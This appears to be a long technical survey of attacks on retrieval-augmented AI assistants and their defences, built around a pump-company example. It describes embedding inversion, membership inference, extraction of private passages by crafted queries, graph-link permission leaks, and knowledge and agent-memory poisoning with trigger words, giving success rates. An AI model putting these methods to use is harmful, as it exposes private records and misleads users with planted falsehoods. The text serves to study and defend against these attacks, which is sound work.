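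A determined attacker would probably do better than these figures. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and did not use beam search, which more than doubled exact recovery in Morris and colleagues' test. Training the two models for the OpenAI attack took about 62 hours on five GPUs, or roughly $300 at an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour.

### Short texts and long chunks

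The pump company's chunks are 300 tokens long, far longer than the texts in these tests, and longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. From the embeddings of OpenAI's older model, Morris and colleagues recovered the exact text of 60.9% of passages about 32 tokens long, but only 8.0% of those about 81 tokens long.

Even so, the longer reconstructions had most of the right words, with a token F1 of 84. On news articles cut to 128 tokens, a kind of text that vec2text had not trained on, token F1 fell to 52. Some of that score comes from words like "the" and "of", which any guess would include. None of the inversion experiments described here went beyond 128 tokens, so the 92% figure can't be used as the risk to a 300-token contract clause. A thief would more likely learn that the clause concerns Halden's payment terms, but might not learn that they are 30 days.

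But pipelines also embed many short texts. A support ticket may be only one line long, and the application embeds every question a user types. Raelijohn and colleagues give the example of a homework helper that searches public school materials. The documents are harmless, but a pupil's question may mention their name, their age or a relative's illness. If the application logs the embeddings of questions, these details are at risk because inversion recovers short texts best.

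### Names and other details

The exact-match rate can also understate the harm, because an attacker may need only one name. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, each containing at least one invented patient name. It recovered 26.0% of the notes exactly, but 89.2% of the full names. Some of the other names came out slightly garbled, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

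Huang and colleagues got similar results without querying the embedding model. Given 4,000 leaked notes and their embeddings, the attack recovered 99% of the ages and 79% of the diseases in the first sentences of other notes. A simpler attack trained on the same leak recovered 8% of the ages. These sentences are very regular, usually opening with the patient's age and sex, so the attack may do worse on freer writing. On ordinary news sentences, its ROUGE-L score was only 10 to 13 out of 100.

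Claims about leaked information also need careful reading. Zhang and colleagues report that ZSinvert leaked information in 82% to 92% of cases, depending on the embedding model, when tested on a sample of emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. GPT-4 judged whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original, so a reconstruction that revealed only the topic could count. Some revealed more, including an ungrammatical one that still made clear that the recipient had been promoted to managing director.

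### When the plain text is already there

If a stolen database holds the chunks' text as well as their embeddings, the thief can read the text without inverting the embeddings. For companies that store both together, securing the text fields matters far more than any of the percentages above.

Inversion matters when someone can get the embeddings but not the text. A company may keep its documents on its own systems and send only embeddings to an outside search service. It may encrypt the text but leave the embeddings readable so the database can search them. Embeddings can also remain in caches, logs and backups after the company deletes the original document. If a former customer asks the company to erase their data, deleting the text but keeping its embedding may not be enough.

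### Adding noise

The simplest defence adds a small random number to each entry of an embedding before storing it:

e′ = e + σz

Here z is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. For an embedding with d entries, the noise typically has length σ√d. With d = 768 and σ = 0.01, the noise has length about 0.28, while the embedding has length 1. With σ = 0.1, the noise has length about 2.8, nearly three times the length of the embedding.

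Morris and colleagues found that adding noise to embeddings at σ = 0.01 reduced retrieval quality by only 2%, while vec2text's score on BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words, fell to 13% of its original value. At σ = 0.1, retrieval stopped working almost entirely. They warned, however, that they had trained their attack only on clean embeddings and that one trained on noisy embeddings might do better.

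*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) adds a model that removes noise from embeddings before vec2text converts them to text. The model was trained only on noisy embeddings. The scores below are out of 100, for GTR-base with noise of σ = 0.01.

| Attack | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text on clean embeddings | 63 | 87 |
| vec2text on noisy embeddings | 13 | 50 |
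| vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | 19 | 58 |
| vec2text with noise removal | 49 | 77 |

The attack therefore regained most of the accuracy lost to the noise. It also worked on unfamiliar material, with a token F1 of 77 on medical exam questions, compared with 85 without noise. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.02 reduced token F1 on the main test only to 72. The attacker has to know the noise level, but can estimate it to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times to a service that adds fresh noise to each reply. All these tests used texts of at most 32 tokens, so they provide little evidence about long chunks.

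Zhang and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that adding noise to embeddings doesn't protect them, because ZSinvert's token F1 on GTR-base stayed at about 54 with σ = 0.01. When Wang and colleagues ran ZSinvert, they got 15. The gap is very large, even though the two teams used different test texts and trained the correction model differently. The noise-removal results are stronger evidence against noise as a defense.

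Another cheap defence multiplies every embedding by a secret number s. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, point out that an attacker can undo it by rescaling each embedding to length 1. For any positive s,

se / ‖se‖ = e / ‖e‖

so the secret number cancels out.

### Learned protection

Adding noise to an embedding disturbs all the information in it, including the useful parts. *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents Eguard, a defence that instead trains a network to transform embeddings, removing information that could be used to reconstruct the text while keeping the information required for a task.

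The reported results are much better than those for noise. With embeddings from a T5 model, an inversion attack's token F1 on film-review sentences fell from 94 to 5. Accuracy at judging whether the reviews were positive fell only from 94.3% to 93.8%, and accuracy at finding similar questions from 96.9% to 96.7%. Training the models that use the embeddings took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long per batch, but a company needs to spend this extra time only once.

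Eguard learns to preserve performance on particular tasks, so a company would have to check that its own searches still work. Protection and accuracy both dropped when Liu and colleagues applied it to an embedding model it had not been trained on. The main tests used an attack that reconstructs the text in a single pass, without vec2text's rounds of correction. The published formula for the training goal also rewards the network for keeping more information about the text, which is the opposite of the stated aim. This may be only a sign error, but it makes the method harder to reproduce.

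Liu and colleagues report that Eguard also resists attackers who train on protected embeddings. Adding noise to embeddings seemed effective too, until someone designed an attack that accounted for it, so independent attempts to break Eguard would be more useful than further tests by its designers.

### Decoy queries

Feng and colleagues' defence stores the embeddings of decoy queries in the database instead of the document's own embedding. A language model writes ten of these short queries for each document, choosing ones the document could answer. When a user's question matches a decoy, the system uses a separate table to find the document linked to it.

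For the Halden contract, one decoy might be the question "What are Halden's payment terms?" Someone who inverts its embedding learns that the company has a contract with Halden, but not that the terms are 30 days. This only works if the decoys leave out the answers. Some of the generated queries are statements instead of questions. In the tests, each document's ten decoys together contained 48% to 80% of the document's words, depending on the collection.

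Feng and colleagues tested the defence on ten document collections, with every document cut to 32 tokens. They measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in single words. Vec2text averaged 91 out of 100 without a defence, 40 with noise of σ = 0.01, and 27 with decoys. The average with decoys rose to 34 when the attacker knew about them and tried to piece a document together from all ten. That is a fairly small rise for an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. The noise figure, however, comes from an attack that did not try to remove the noise.

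Retrieval quality stayed about the same on most collections. The worst result was on a collection that matches arguments with counterarguments, where the ranking score fell from 0.41 to 0.34. The larger drawback is the extra storage and preparation. The pump company would store 2 million embeddings instead of 200,000, and a language model would have to read every chunk and write its decoys. The company would also have to keep the linking table away from the database host, since it shows which decoys belong together.

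### Encryption

Encryption protects embeddings without changing what they contain, so it adds little overhead and doesn't affect search results. If the pump company encrypts its database on disk and keeps the key elsewhere, a stolen backup is useless to the thief. But an ordinary vector database has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them with a query, so an intruder on the running server, or a dishonest employee of the hosting firm, can still copy the decrypted embeddings.

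Homomorphic encryption lets a host calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result, so it could compute similarity scores without seeing the embeddings. Researchers proposed it for comparing text embeddings as early as 2022. These calculations are far slower than ordinary ones, which is a serious problem for a database that compares each question with many stored embeddings.

A company can also run the search on its own machines, so that no outside host handles readable embeddings. Its staff and anyone who breaks in could still copy them, so the embeddings need access rules as strict as those for the documents they came from.

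## Getting private documents out of a retrieval system

Someone who can only ask questions has no embeddings to invert. But the application will search the private store for them and pass what it finds to a model that writes answers. An attacker in this position may have one of three aims:

- **Membership inference** means finding out whether a particular document is in the store.
- **Targeted extraction** means getting the contents of a record the attacker already knows about, such as the Halden contract.
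- **Broad extraction** means recovering as much of the store as possible over many questions, without knowing in advance what it holds.

Private text can also leak without an attacker. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a medical assistant whose answer to a question about the side effects of radiation therapy includes details from an identifiable patient's records.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

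The existence of a document can be sensitive. If an addiction clinic's store contains a record about someone, that person has probably been a patient, whatever the record says.

*Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, 2024) describes an attack that tests whether a particular document is in the database. The attacker, who already has a copy of the document, includes its text in a question. This makes the question's embedding very similar to the document's, so the search retrieves the document if it is there. The question also asks the model whether that text appears in its context, and the attacker uses the yes or no answer to guess whether the database contains the document. If the service reveals the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the attacker can use a classifier on them to refine the guess.

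In *Generating Is Believing*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) present an attack that tests whether a retrieval system holds a particular document by measuring how similar the system's answer is to it. An answer generated with the document in the model's context should be closer to it in meaning. The attack doesn't need a yes or no answer from the model, which could refuse to discuss what is in its context. They report strong results compared with five earlier attacks, and success against three defences.

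As with filters, false alarms add up when an attacker tries many documents. If a test is right 90% of the time and 10 of 1,000 letters are in the store, the test flags 108 letters, but only 9 of them, about 8%, are in the store. The attack is much more useful to someone who has one letter and good reason to suspect the company holds it.

The same technique can help users by auditing whether a retrieval system has taken in their personal data. Xu and colleagues list one such method, called S-RAG.

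### Copying out a known record

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, divide an extraction query into two parts. One steers the search towards the text the attacker wants, and the other gets the model to repeat what the search found. Steering is easy for an attacker who knows which record they want. For example, a question about Halden's payment terms will retrieve the payment clause. The main obstacle is then getting the model to repeat the clause.

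*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often assistants reproduced retrieved passages under six published attacks, including one from *The Good and the Bad* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Each attack sent 200 queries to assistants that searched a collection of Enron emails. A query succeeded if the answer reproduced more than half of at least one retrieved passage, as measured by ROUGE-L. The table shows the success rates of two attacks, averaged over three versions of the retrieval system.

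| Model | Zeng and colleagues' attack | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5% | 4.0% |
| o4-mini | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 14.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 97.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 appears safe against one attack and highly vulnerable to the other, so a company learns very little by testing its assistant with a single attack. These queries covered the whole store rather than targeting one record, but a targeted attack relies on the same copying step.

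Models that scored higher on a test of instruction-following also tended to leak more, although the correlation was moderate (0.58). Leakage also rose with faithfulness, which is how closely answers stick to the retrieved passages. Summarising passages before the model reads them reduced leakage but made answers less faithful. Developers want models that follow instructions and stay close to their sources, so they can't expect better models to remove this problem.

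*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that an earlier study extracted text from all 25 production GPTs it tested, using at most two queries for each.

### Collecting unknown content over many questions

An attacker who wants the whole store has to keep finding passages they haven't seen. In the LeakDojo tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the total leak was close to a simple product:

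leakage ≈ (share of queries that trigger copying) × (distinct passages retrieved / most that could be retrieved)

The strongest attack on GPT-5.1 with the Enron emails came from *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024). The attack automates the search for new passages. It triggered copying in 99.0% of queries and retrieved 85.7% of the possible passages. Multiplying these two rates gives 84.8%, close to the measured leakage of 83.2%.

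Other attacks never ask for a copy. They ask ordinary questions and collect the facts in the answers. RAGCRAWLER, which Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Connect the Dots*, keeps a graph of the things it has learned about and the relations between them, and uses gaps in the graph to choose its next question. If it knows the fixes for two software faults but not for a third, it asks about the third. Its aim is to maximise coverage over B questions:

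coverage = |D(q₁) ∪ D(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D(q_B)| / |D|

Here D(q) is the set of documents that the search retrieves for question q, and |D| is the number of documents in the store. The union counts each document once, however often the search returns it.

Yao and colleagues tested RAGCRAWLER, an attack that asks ordinary questions, on stores of 1,000 documents from each of four collections, three medical and one scientific. They paired each store with four models. With 1,000 questions, RAGCRAWLER covered 66.8% of the documents on average. IKEA, an earlier attack of the same kind, covered 46.1%. RAGThief, which asks for copies, covered 9.6% on average and none when the model was GPT-4o-mini. Running RAGCRAWLER's own language model cost about 33 to 53 cents per store, excluding any fees for the service under attack.

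These figures overstate how much the attacker ends up with. A document counts as covered once the search retrieves it for a question that the model doesn't refuse, even if the answer uses only one sentence of it. As a more practical test, Yao and colleagues built substitute assistants from the stolen answers. These answered between 38% and 53% of test questions, so they were useful but far from copies of the original.

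The stores were also small. The search returned ten documents per question, so 1,000 questions produced enough results to include each document ten times on average. The pump company's store has 200,000 chunks, and its search could return five per question. At that rate, 1,000 questions could reach at most 5,000 chunks, or 2.5% of the store, and reaching half would take at least 20,000 questions. But a competitor who only wants supplier prices may need far less than 2.5% of the store.

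These attacks rank differently in different studies. The DGEA attack did best at retrieving distinct passages in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, where 60.9% of the passages it retrieved were new, compared with 24.5% for IKEA. In the LeakDojo tests, DGEA was usually the worst at this. DGEA tunes its queries against a particular embedding model, and Qi and colleagues found that it works well only when the victim uses the same model, which may explain the different results. An attacker who can identify the store's embedding model therefore has an advantage here too.

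### How access rights get lost

An employee may not need any of these attacks to get a private document. Suppose the pump company's board has a memo about dropping Halden in March. The finance director can open it, but the accounts clerk can't. If both ask the assistant whether anything is changing with Halden, it should use the memo only in its answer to the director.

The file server stores the memo's access list with the file. The ingestion program usually runs under an account that can read every folder, and it may extract only the text. Unless the developer copies the access list to every chunk, the vector database has no record that the clerk is not allowed to read the memo. A copied list can also go out of date when someone changes the permissions on the original file.

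Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, describe the underlying problem as a gap between relevance and authorisation. A search should return only documents that pass two tests:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

The first test checks whether document d is relevant enough to the question q, with θ as the minimum score. The second checks whether the policy P lets user u read d. Ordinary vector search applies only the first.

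Arceo and Narsing, who work at the software company Red Hat, tested OGX, the open-source system in which they implemented their design. They created finance, engineering and legal departments that shared a store of 300 documents, and had users ask about other departments' files. Without a check on access rights, 98% to 100% of these questions retrieved at least one forbidden passage; with the check, none did. The test is small and artificial, and the high failure rate without the check is unsurprising because every question was about forbidden files and nothing blocked them.

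More usefully, the check stopped all 90 queries that tried to extract another department's data. Without it, between 62% and 80% retrieved forbidden passages. With the check in place, the model cannot reveal those passages, however persuasive the question, because it never receives them. The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. It has to run on the server, because an employee could otherwise bypass it by calling the search service directly.

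### Checking rights before or after the search

A retrieval system can check a user's access rights before the search, so that it ranks only passages the user may read, or after the search, by removing forbidden passages from the ranked results. Either method keeps a private document hidden from a user who lacks access to it, as long as the check happens before the passages reach the model.

If the application retrieves the five closest passages and all of them come from board papers, removing them afterwards leaves the clerk with nothing, even if the sixth was the contract clause they needed. The clerk may also infer from an unexpectedly empty result that hidden documents on the subject exist.

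Arceo and Narsing measured the loss by the share of relevant, permitted passages that appeared in the top five results. When the filter was applied after the search, this share fell from 1.000 in a store of 100 chunks to 0.100 in a store of 1,000 and 0.002 in a store of 50,000. It fell in exact inverse proportion to the store's size, as if the ranking could not distinguish the user's passages from anyone else's. Real departments write about different things, so a real company would probably lose less. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid the loss, and Arceo and Narsing recommend them for any production system.

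Access rights can also differ within a document. A hospital's billing clerk may need a patient's address but not the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues cite AC-RAG, a 2025 proof of concept for sensitive patient profiles, as an example of fine-grained authorisation in retrieval. Fine-grained authorisation takes more work than copying a file's access list, because someone has to decide which parts of each record a role may see.

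Checks on the search don't cover every copy of the data. In *SoK: Privacy Risks and Mitigations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) warn about answers that remain in logs, conversation histories and caches. If the assistant caches the director's answer about Halden and reuses it when the clerk asks the same question, the memo leaks without a new search.

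### Leaks across graph links

Some systems combine vector search with a knowledge graph, a network that links documents to the people, companies and things they mention. The system first finds relevant passages, then follows links from the names in them to gather related material. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents, but the links can lead to documents the user has no right to see, even if the system correctly checked the user's access to the first passages.

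The vector search correctly returns only the Halden contract for the clerk. The contract mentions Halden, which the graph also links to the board memo. If the system checks access rights only during the vector search, it follows these links and adds the memo to the clerk's context.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens with ordinary questions and no planted documents.

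| Collection | Questions that brought in forbidden material |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented company documents | 95% |
| 50,000 Enron emails | 69.5% |
| 887 sections of US company filings | 8.5% |

Vector search alone brought no forbidden items into the model's context. The rate depends on how densely names connect the documents, so a company whose departments share suppliers and systems is more exposed. The filings are public, and Thornton divided them by sector to simulate separate owners. The percentages count forbidden items that reached the context, some of which might never appear in an answer.

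Checking rights again at every link reduced the measured leakage to zero in all three collections and added little delay. This works only if the labels are trustworthy, so the system should assign them during ingestion. An attacker who can label their own uploads could bypass the check.

Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that graph systems may leak less raw text, but they make it much easier for an outsider to extract names and the relationships between them.

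### Differential privacy and synthetic documents

Authorisation decides who may use a document. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one document can affect what the system reveals. Let M be a system that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two stores that differ by one document. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

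A small ε means the outputs look nearly the same with or without the document, which limits membership inference. If an attacker starts with a 50% belief that a document is in the store, seeing the output can raise that belief to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1.

The guarantee weakens with each question. Under the simplest accounting, 1,000 answers with ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 100, which is practically no protection. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with the number of questions.

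DP-SynRAG, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues describe, avoids this by using the privacy budget once, to create a synthetic collection under differential privacy. The assistant searches only that collection, so further questions use no more of the budget. SAGE also replaces private documents with synthetic ones. But synthetic text has no formal privacy guarantee unless the process that generates it provides one, since a model rewriting a patient's record may repeat details from it.

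Neither approach suits the clerk's question. Halden's 30-day terms appear in only one contract, and a differentially private answer must be almost as likely without that contract as with it, so the system can't state the terms reliably. These methods are better for finding patterns across many records, such as the most common pump faults in thousands of support tickets.

### Disclosure spread over many answers

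Authorisation also can't stop someone from collecting answers they are entitled to. A company may let a customer ask its support assistant about any fault, but not want them to copy its whole repair collection.

An output filter that judges answers one at a time is likely to miss a secret revealed across several answers. Suppose a pump company's board plans to drop a supplier, Halden's, and the company's filter blocks any statement that it is dropping a supplier. A clerk learns from separate answers that one castings contract will not renew in March, that Halden's is the only castings contract ending in March, and that purchasing is visiting other foundries. Each answer passes the filter, but together they reveal most of the board's plan. To catch this, the filter would have to compare each new answer with everything the clerk has already learned.

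Filters on questions have the same weakness. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a model that screened queries for extraction attempts blocked most attacks that asked for copies but was ineffective against IKEA. A similar detector tested by Yao and colleagues flagged 1.07% of RAGCRAWLER's questions. Requiring a minimum similarity score of 0.5 or more cut retrieval to almost nothing for nearly all the attacks Qi and colleagues tested, but it also removed many passages that honest users needed.

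Monitoring therefore has to cover a user's whole history. Xu and colleagues found only a few defences against this kind of aggregate leak, including DP-SynRAG and SEAL-Tag, which combines evidence about personal data across a sequence of queries. Yao and colleagues suggest tracing how queries relate to one another, but did not test this. A company could also count the distinct passages retrieved for each user, since a crawler has to keep reaching new ones. But an attacker could spread the questions over several accounts, and a new employee learning the job might look much like a crawler.

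## Planting false documents in a knowledge base

Knowledge poisoning means adding or altering stored content so that the search retrieves it and it changes the model's answers. Someone who can edit the company wiki could do this, whereas a customer who collects answers only takes information out of the store. If someone at the pump company saves a page giving Halden's payment terms as 90 days, the clerk may get that answer even though the contract says 30. The page makes a false claim but contains no hidden command. Access rules don't prevent this attack, because the clerk is allowed to read the wiki.

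### What a planted passage has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The planted passage must rank among the top k results for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must base its answer on the passage's claim when given the passage (the generation condition).

Formally, the attacker picks M questions q₁ to q_M, chooses a false answer aᵢ for each, and adds a set of passages Γ to the document collection D. The aim is to maximise the share of questions that get the false answer:

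max over Γ of (1/M) Σᵢ 1[G(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = aᵢ]

Here R returns the k passages closest to the question, G is the model's answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the answer matches aᵢ and 0 if it doesn't.

To meet the retrieval condition, a planted passage only has to outscore the k-th best genuine one, because the ranking doesn't depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true. In the earlier example with k = 2, the clerk's question retrieved the Halden contract with a score of 0.96 and a wiki page with 0.80. A false page scoring 0.90 would replace the wiki page, and the model would receive one passage with "30 days" and another with "90 days".

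An attacker meets the generation condition by exploiting the model's reliance on what it retrieves. Developers add retrieval so that the model will use the company's documents instead of its own memory, and it will use a false document as readily as a true one.

Zou and colleagues compared several kinds of planted text on Natural Questions, a public collection of questions with a store of Wikipedia passages. Text that met only one condition mostly failed.

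| Planted text | Planted passages retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but makes no claim | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text tuned for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| Text tuned only to steer the model | 0% | 2% |
| Plain false claim, not tuned for retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% |

Plain false claims worked surprisingly well. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the search retrieved 99% of these claims and the attack always succeeded. An attacker who has permission to save a page on the right subject may therefore need no technical skill.

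### Five passages per question

The main PoisonedRAG tests used stores of 2.7 million texts for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA and 8.8 million for MS-MARCO, a collection of web passages. Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions from each and planted five passages per question. In this version of the attack, the attacker could not read the store or query either the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

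A larger knowledge base gave little protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages in it, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets. A planted passage competes only with the best genuine passages for its question, so adding millions of irrelevant ones makes no difference.

The 97% figure depends on the attacker having planted as many passages as the search retrieved. Both numbers were five, so the model often received no genuine evidence. The success rate fell when the search retrieved more than five passages. It was also lower against an agent that could search several times before answering, at 72% on Natural Questions and 52% on MS-MARCO.

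### One document per question

Planting five documents for every question gives the company five chances to notice the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested another single-document attack on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. In the same paper, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 30% to 46% of questions from Natural Questions when restricted to one document.

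The stores in these tests were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 of the 2.7 million genuine passages and added 100 planted documents, which made up 44% to 47% of the store. Nearly half of the passages retrieved for an average question were planted, including some written for other questions. Lu and colleagues counted any planted document as a hit, so their retrieval scores don't show how often the search found the one written for the question being asked.

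Each result also comes from a single run, and different attacks may have been tested on different questions. With the same model, retriever and stated settings, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions targets in the main test and 71% in a later one. That 17-point gap is larger than its lead over the best earlier attack, which was never more than 11 points. The tests show that one planted document can be enough in a small store, but they are weak evidence that ToxicRAG is better than earlier attacks. Lu and colleagues tested no defences.

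### Topics, triggers and refusals

The attacks so far target questions chosen in advance, but they can also affect related questions. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), planted passages reached 75% to 100% of the questions they were written for, 12% to 38% of other questions on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated questions.

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead tried to influence answers across a whole topic. They took contested subjects from the debate website ProCon.org, had a model write dozens of related questions for each, and altered a few documents to favour one side. Another model scored each answer's stance from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). With the Qwen2.5 model, stances moved by 0.49 on average, but they moved by 0.23 even without an attack because the model's answers vary. The attack itself therefore accounts for about 0.26, compared with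 0.09 for PoisonedRAG by the same calculation.

A shift of 0.26 is small compared with the near-total success on factual questions. It may still matter, because a contested question has no single correct answer that would expose the manipulation. In an experiment, people's opinions shifted by more than 16% after they used the poisoned system.

An attack can also stay inactive until a question contains a particular trigger word. *Phantom* (2024) tested this on the Natural Questions dataset with Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The model gave the biased opinion the attacker wanted in 90% of trials when the trigger was "nfl", and in 83% when it was "olympics". A company could easily miss such an attack if the questions it uses to test its assistant don't contain the trigger word.

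With either trigger, a different planted passage made the model refuse to answer in 93% of trials. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) studied such attacks on availability, in which planted documents block answers, and found that existing safety metrics for language models do not capture the weakness. Refusal is often the right response to a harmful request, so a safety test may count it as a success.

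### Poisoned agent memory

Many agents save notes about past tasks and search them when a new task begins. This memory is another knowledge base, and the agent writes to it without a person choosing what to save. Xu and colleagues describe three attacks on it, called AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft. Each plants records that affect what the agent later retrieves, plans or does, and the effect can carry over into new sessions.

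Suppose the pump company's assistant reads a forged email and saves a note that Halden has changed banks. A month later, a different clerk asks it to pay Halden. The assistant finds the note and uses the new account number. Nothing in the clerk's conversation looks suspicious, because the false claim came from the email a month earlier.

When an agent stores summaries in its memory, anyone whose words it might summarise can write to that memory, including strangers who send email. Testing with one question straight after planting a document cannot show how long the damage lasts. Xu and colleagues recommend testing whether planted content triggers an action in a later interaction.

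### Who can write to the store

A folder of signed contracts may have only a few editors, while a staff wiki may have hundreds. For public sources, Zou and colleagues cite an earlier conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

Systems that search the live web are more exposed. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined three systems that research a question online and write a report. Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of the user-generated pages they retrieved. For each system, at least 10 of 11 groups of related questions had a user-generated page that turned up for more than one question. One product-comparison video turned up for 11 questions. Editing one popular page could therefore affect many reports, across more than one system.

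The risk varied by subject. Questions about weight-loss supplements had almost no recurring user-generated pages, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominated the results.

### Whether ordinary questions find the passage

Some attack studies put the malicious text directly in the model's input, without testing whether the search would retrieve it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 public collections, with 100 natural questions from each and one planted text per question. The search never retrieved the planted text without optimisation, but it retrieved optimised text nearly every time on most collections and usually more than 80% of the time on the hardest ones. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per question using OpenAI's embeddings.

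The result for unoptimised text seems to conflict with Zou and colleagues' finding that the search retrieved 48% of plain false claims. The results probably differ because the two teams planted different kinds of text. Chang and colleagues used a general command unrelated to the question, while a false claim, such as one about Halden's payment terms, already shares the question's subject. It may therefore be easier to get planted text retrieved in knowledge poisoning than in attacks that plant commands.

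The optimised attack also needs access to the embedding model the target system uses, or a similar one. OpenAI's model retrieved text tuned on a small Qwen model only 10% of the time, though text tuned on OpenAI's model transferred well to most others. PoisonedRAG needs neither this access nor the user's exact wording. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the target questions, its success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

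### How much genuine evidence competes

Chang and colleagues measured the competition a planted text faces by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine passage, which the text must beat to enter the top five. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, this score averaged about 0.64 and the optimised attack never failed. On MS-MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The attack is therefore most likely to succeed on questions that the knowledge base covers poorly.

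A search of a poisoned knowledge base often returns genuine evidence along with the planted documents. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), this happened for 54.5% of NFCorpus questions. The search returned genuine evidence without any planted documents for only 0.6%. The tests covered only retrieval, so they don't show which source a model would have relied on.

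Other tests suggest that the balance between planted and genuine passages strongly affects whether the attack succeeds. Chang and colleagues report that PoisonedRAG succeeds 58% of the time on Natural Questions with a single planted passage and the Llama 2 7B model, compared with 97% for five passages in the original tests. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) retrieved 50 passages per question instead of five. In that setting, one planted passage never produced the false answer, while five produced it for 66% of questions.

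Retrieving more passages is therefore a partial defence if the store contains enough genuine evidence. It won't help with Halden's payment terms if only one contract states them, because the other 49 passages would be about something else.

### Why fluent poison looks normal

An obvious defence is to look for strange text. A common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising:

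perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Garbled text scores high. But a language model wrote most of the planted passages in PoisonedRAG, and Zou and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to catch them also flagged a large share of genuine texts. Bin Munir and colleagues report that machine-written poison is often more fluent than real web pages. In a company's knowledge base, a badly scanned old support ticket might score higher than the false page. Zou and colleagues also found that removing exact duplicates had no effect on the attack.

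High relevance is also a poor warning sign, because the search is meant to find relevant passages. Like the forged invoice, a false page that gives Halden's terms as 90 days can differ from the true version by only one number.

Many existing defences assume that poisoned text looks different from legitimate text, which Xu and colleagues consider a general weakness. They recommend relying more on where a text came from, how it behaves across many questions, and whether it causes a particular answer. They also found only four defences that act mainly on the knowledge base, far fewer than the attacks that begin there.

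### Combining answers from separate passages

RobustRAG is designed to limit the influence of any false passages that are retrieved. The model processes each passage separately and the results are then combined, so a false passage cannot change how the model processes the others.

A simple vote shows how this can provide a guarantee, although RobustRAG's own rules for combining results are more elaborate. Suppose the attacker controls at most c of the retrieved passages. Among the genuine ones, g support the right answer and w support the most popular wrong answer. The attacker can add at most c votes to the wrong answer, so the right answer is certain to win if

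g > w + c

With ten passages, g = 5, w = 1 and c = 3, the right answer wins whatever the attacker writes. This is called certified robustness. The proof covers every possible attack within the assumed limit, so it is a much stronger guarantee than a good score against known attacks.

Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system provably answers correctly under that limit. According to Xu and colleagues, RobustRAG achieved 69% to 71% on a multiple-choice test and 31% to 38% on an open-ended one. These figures are lower bounds, so accuracy against a real attack may be higher.

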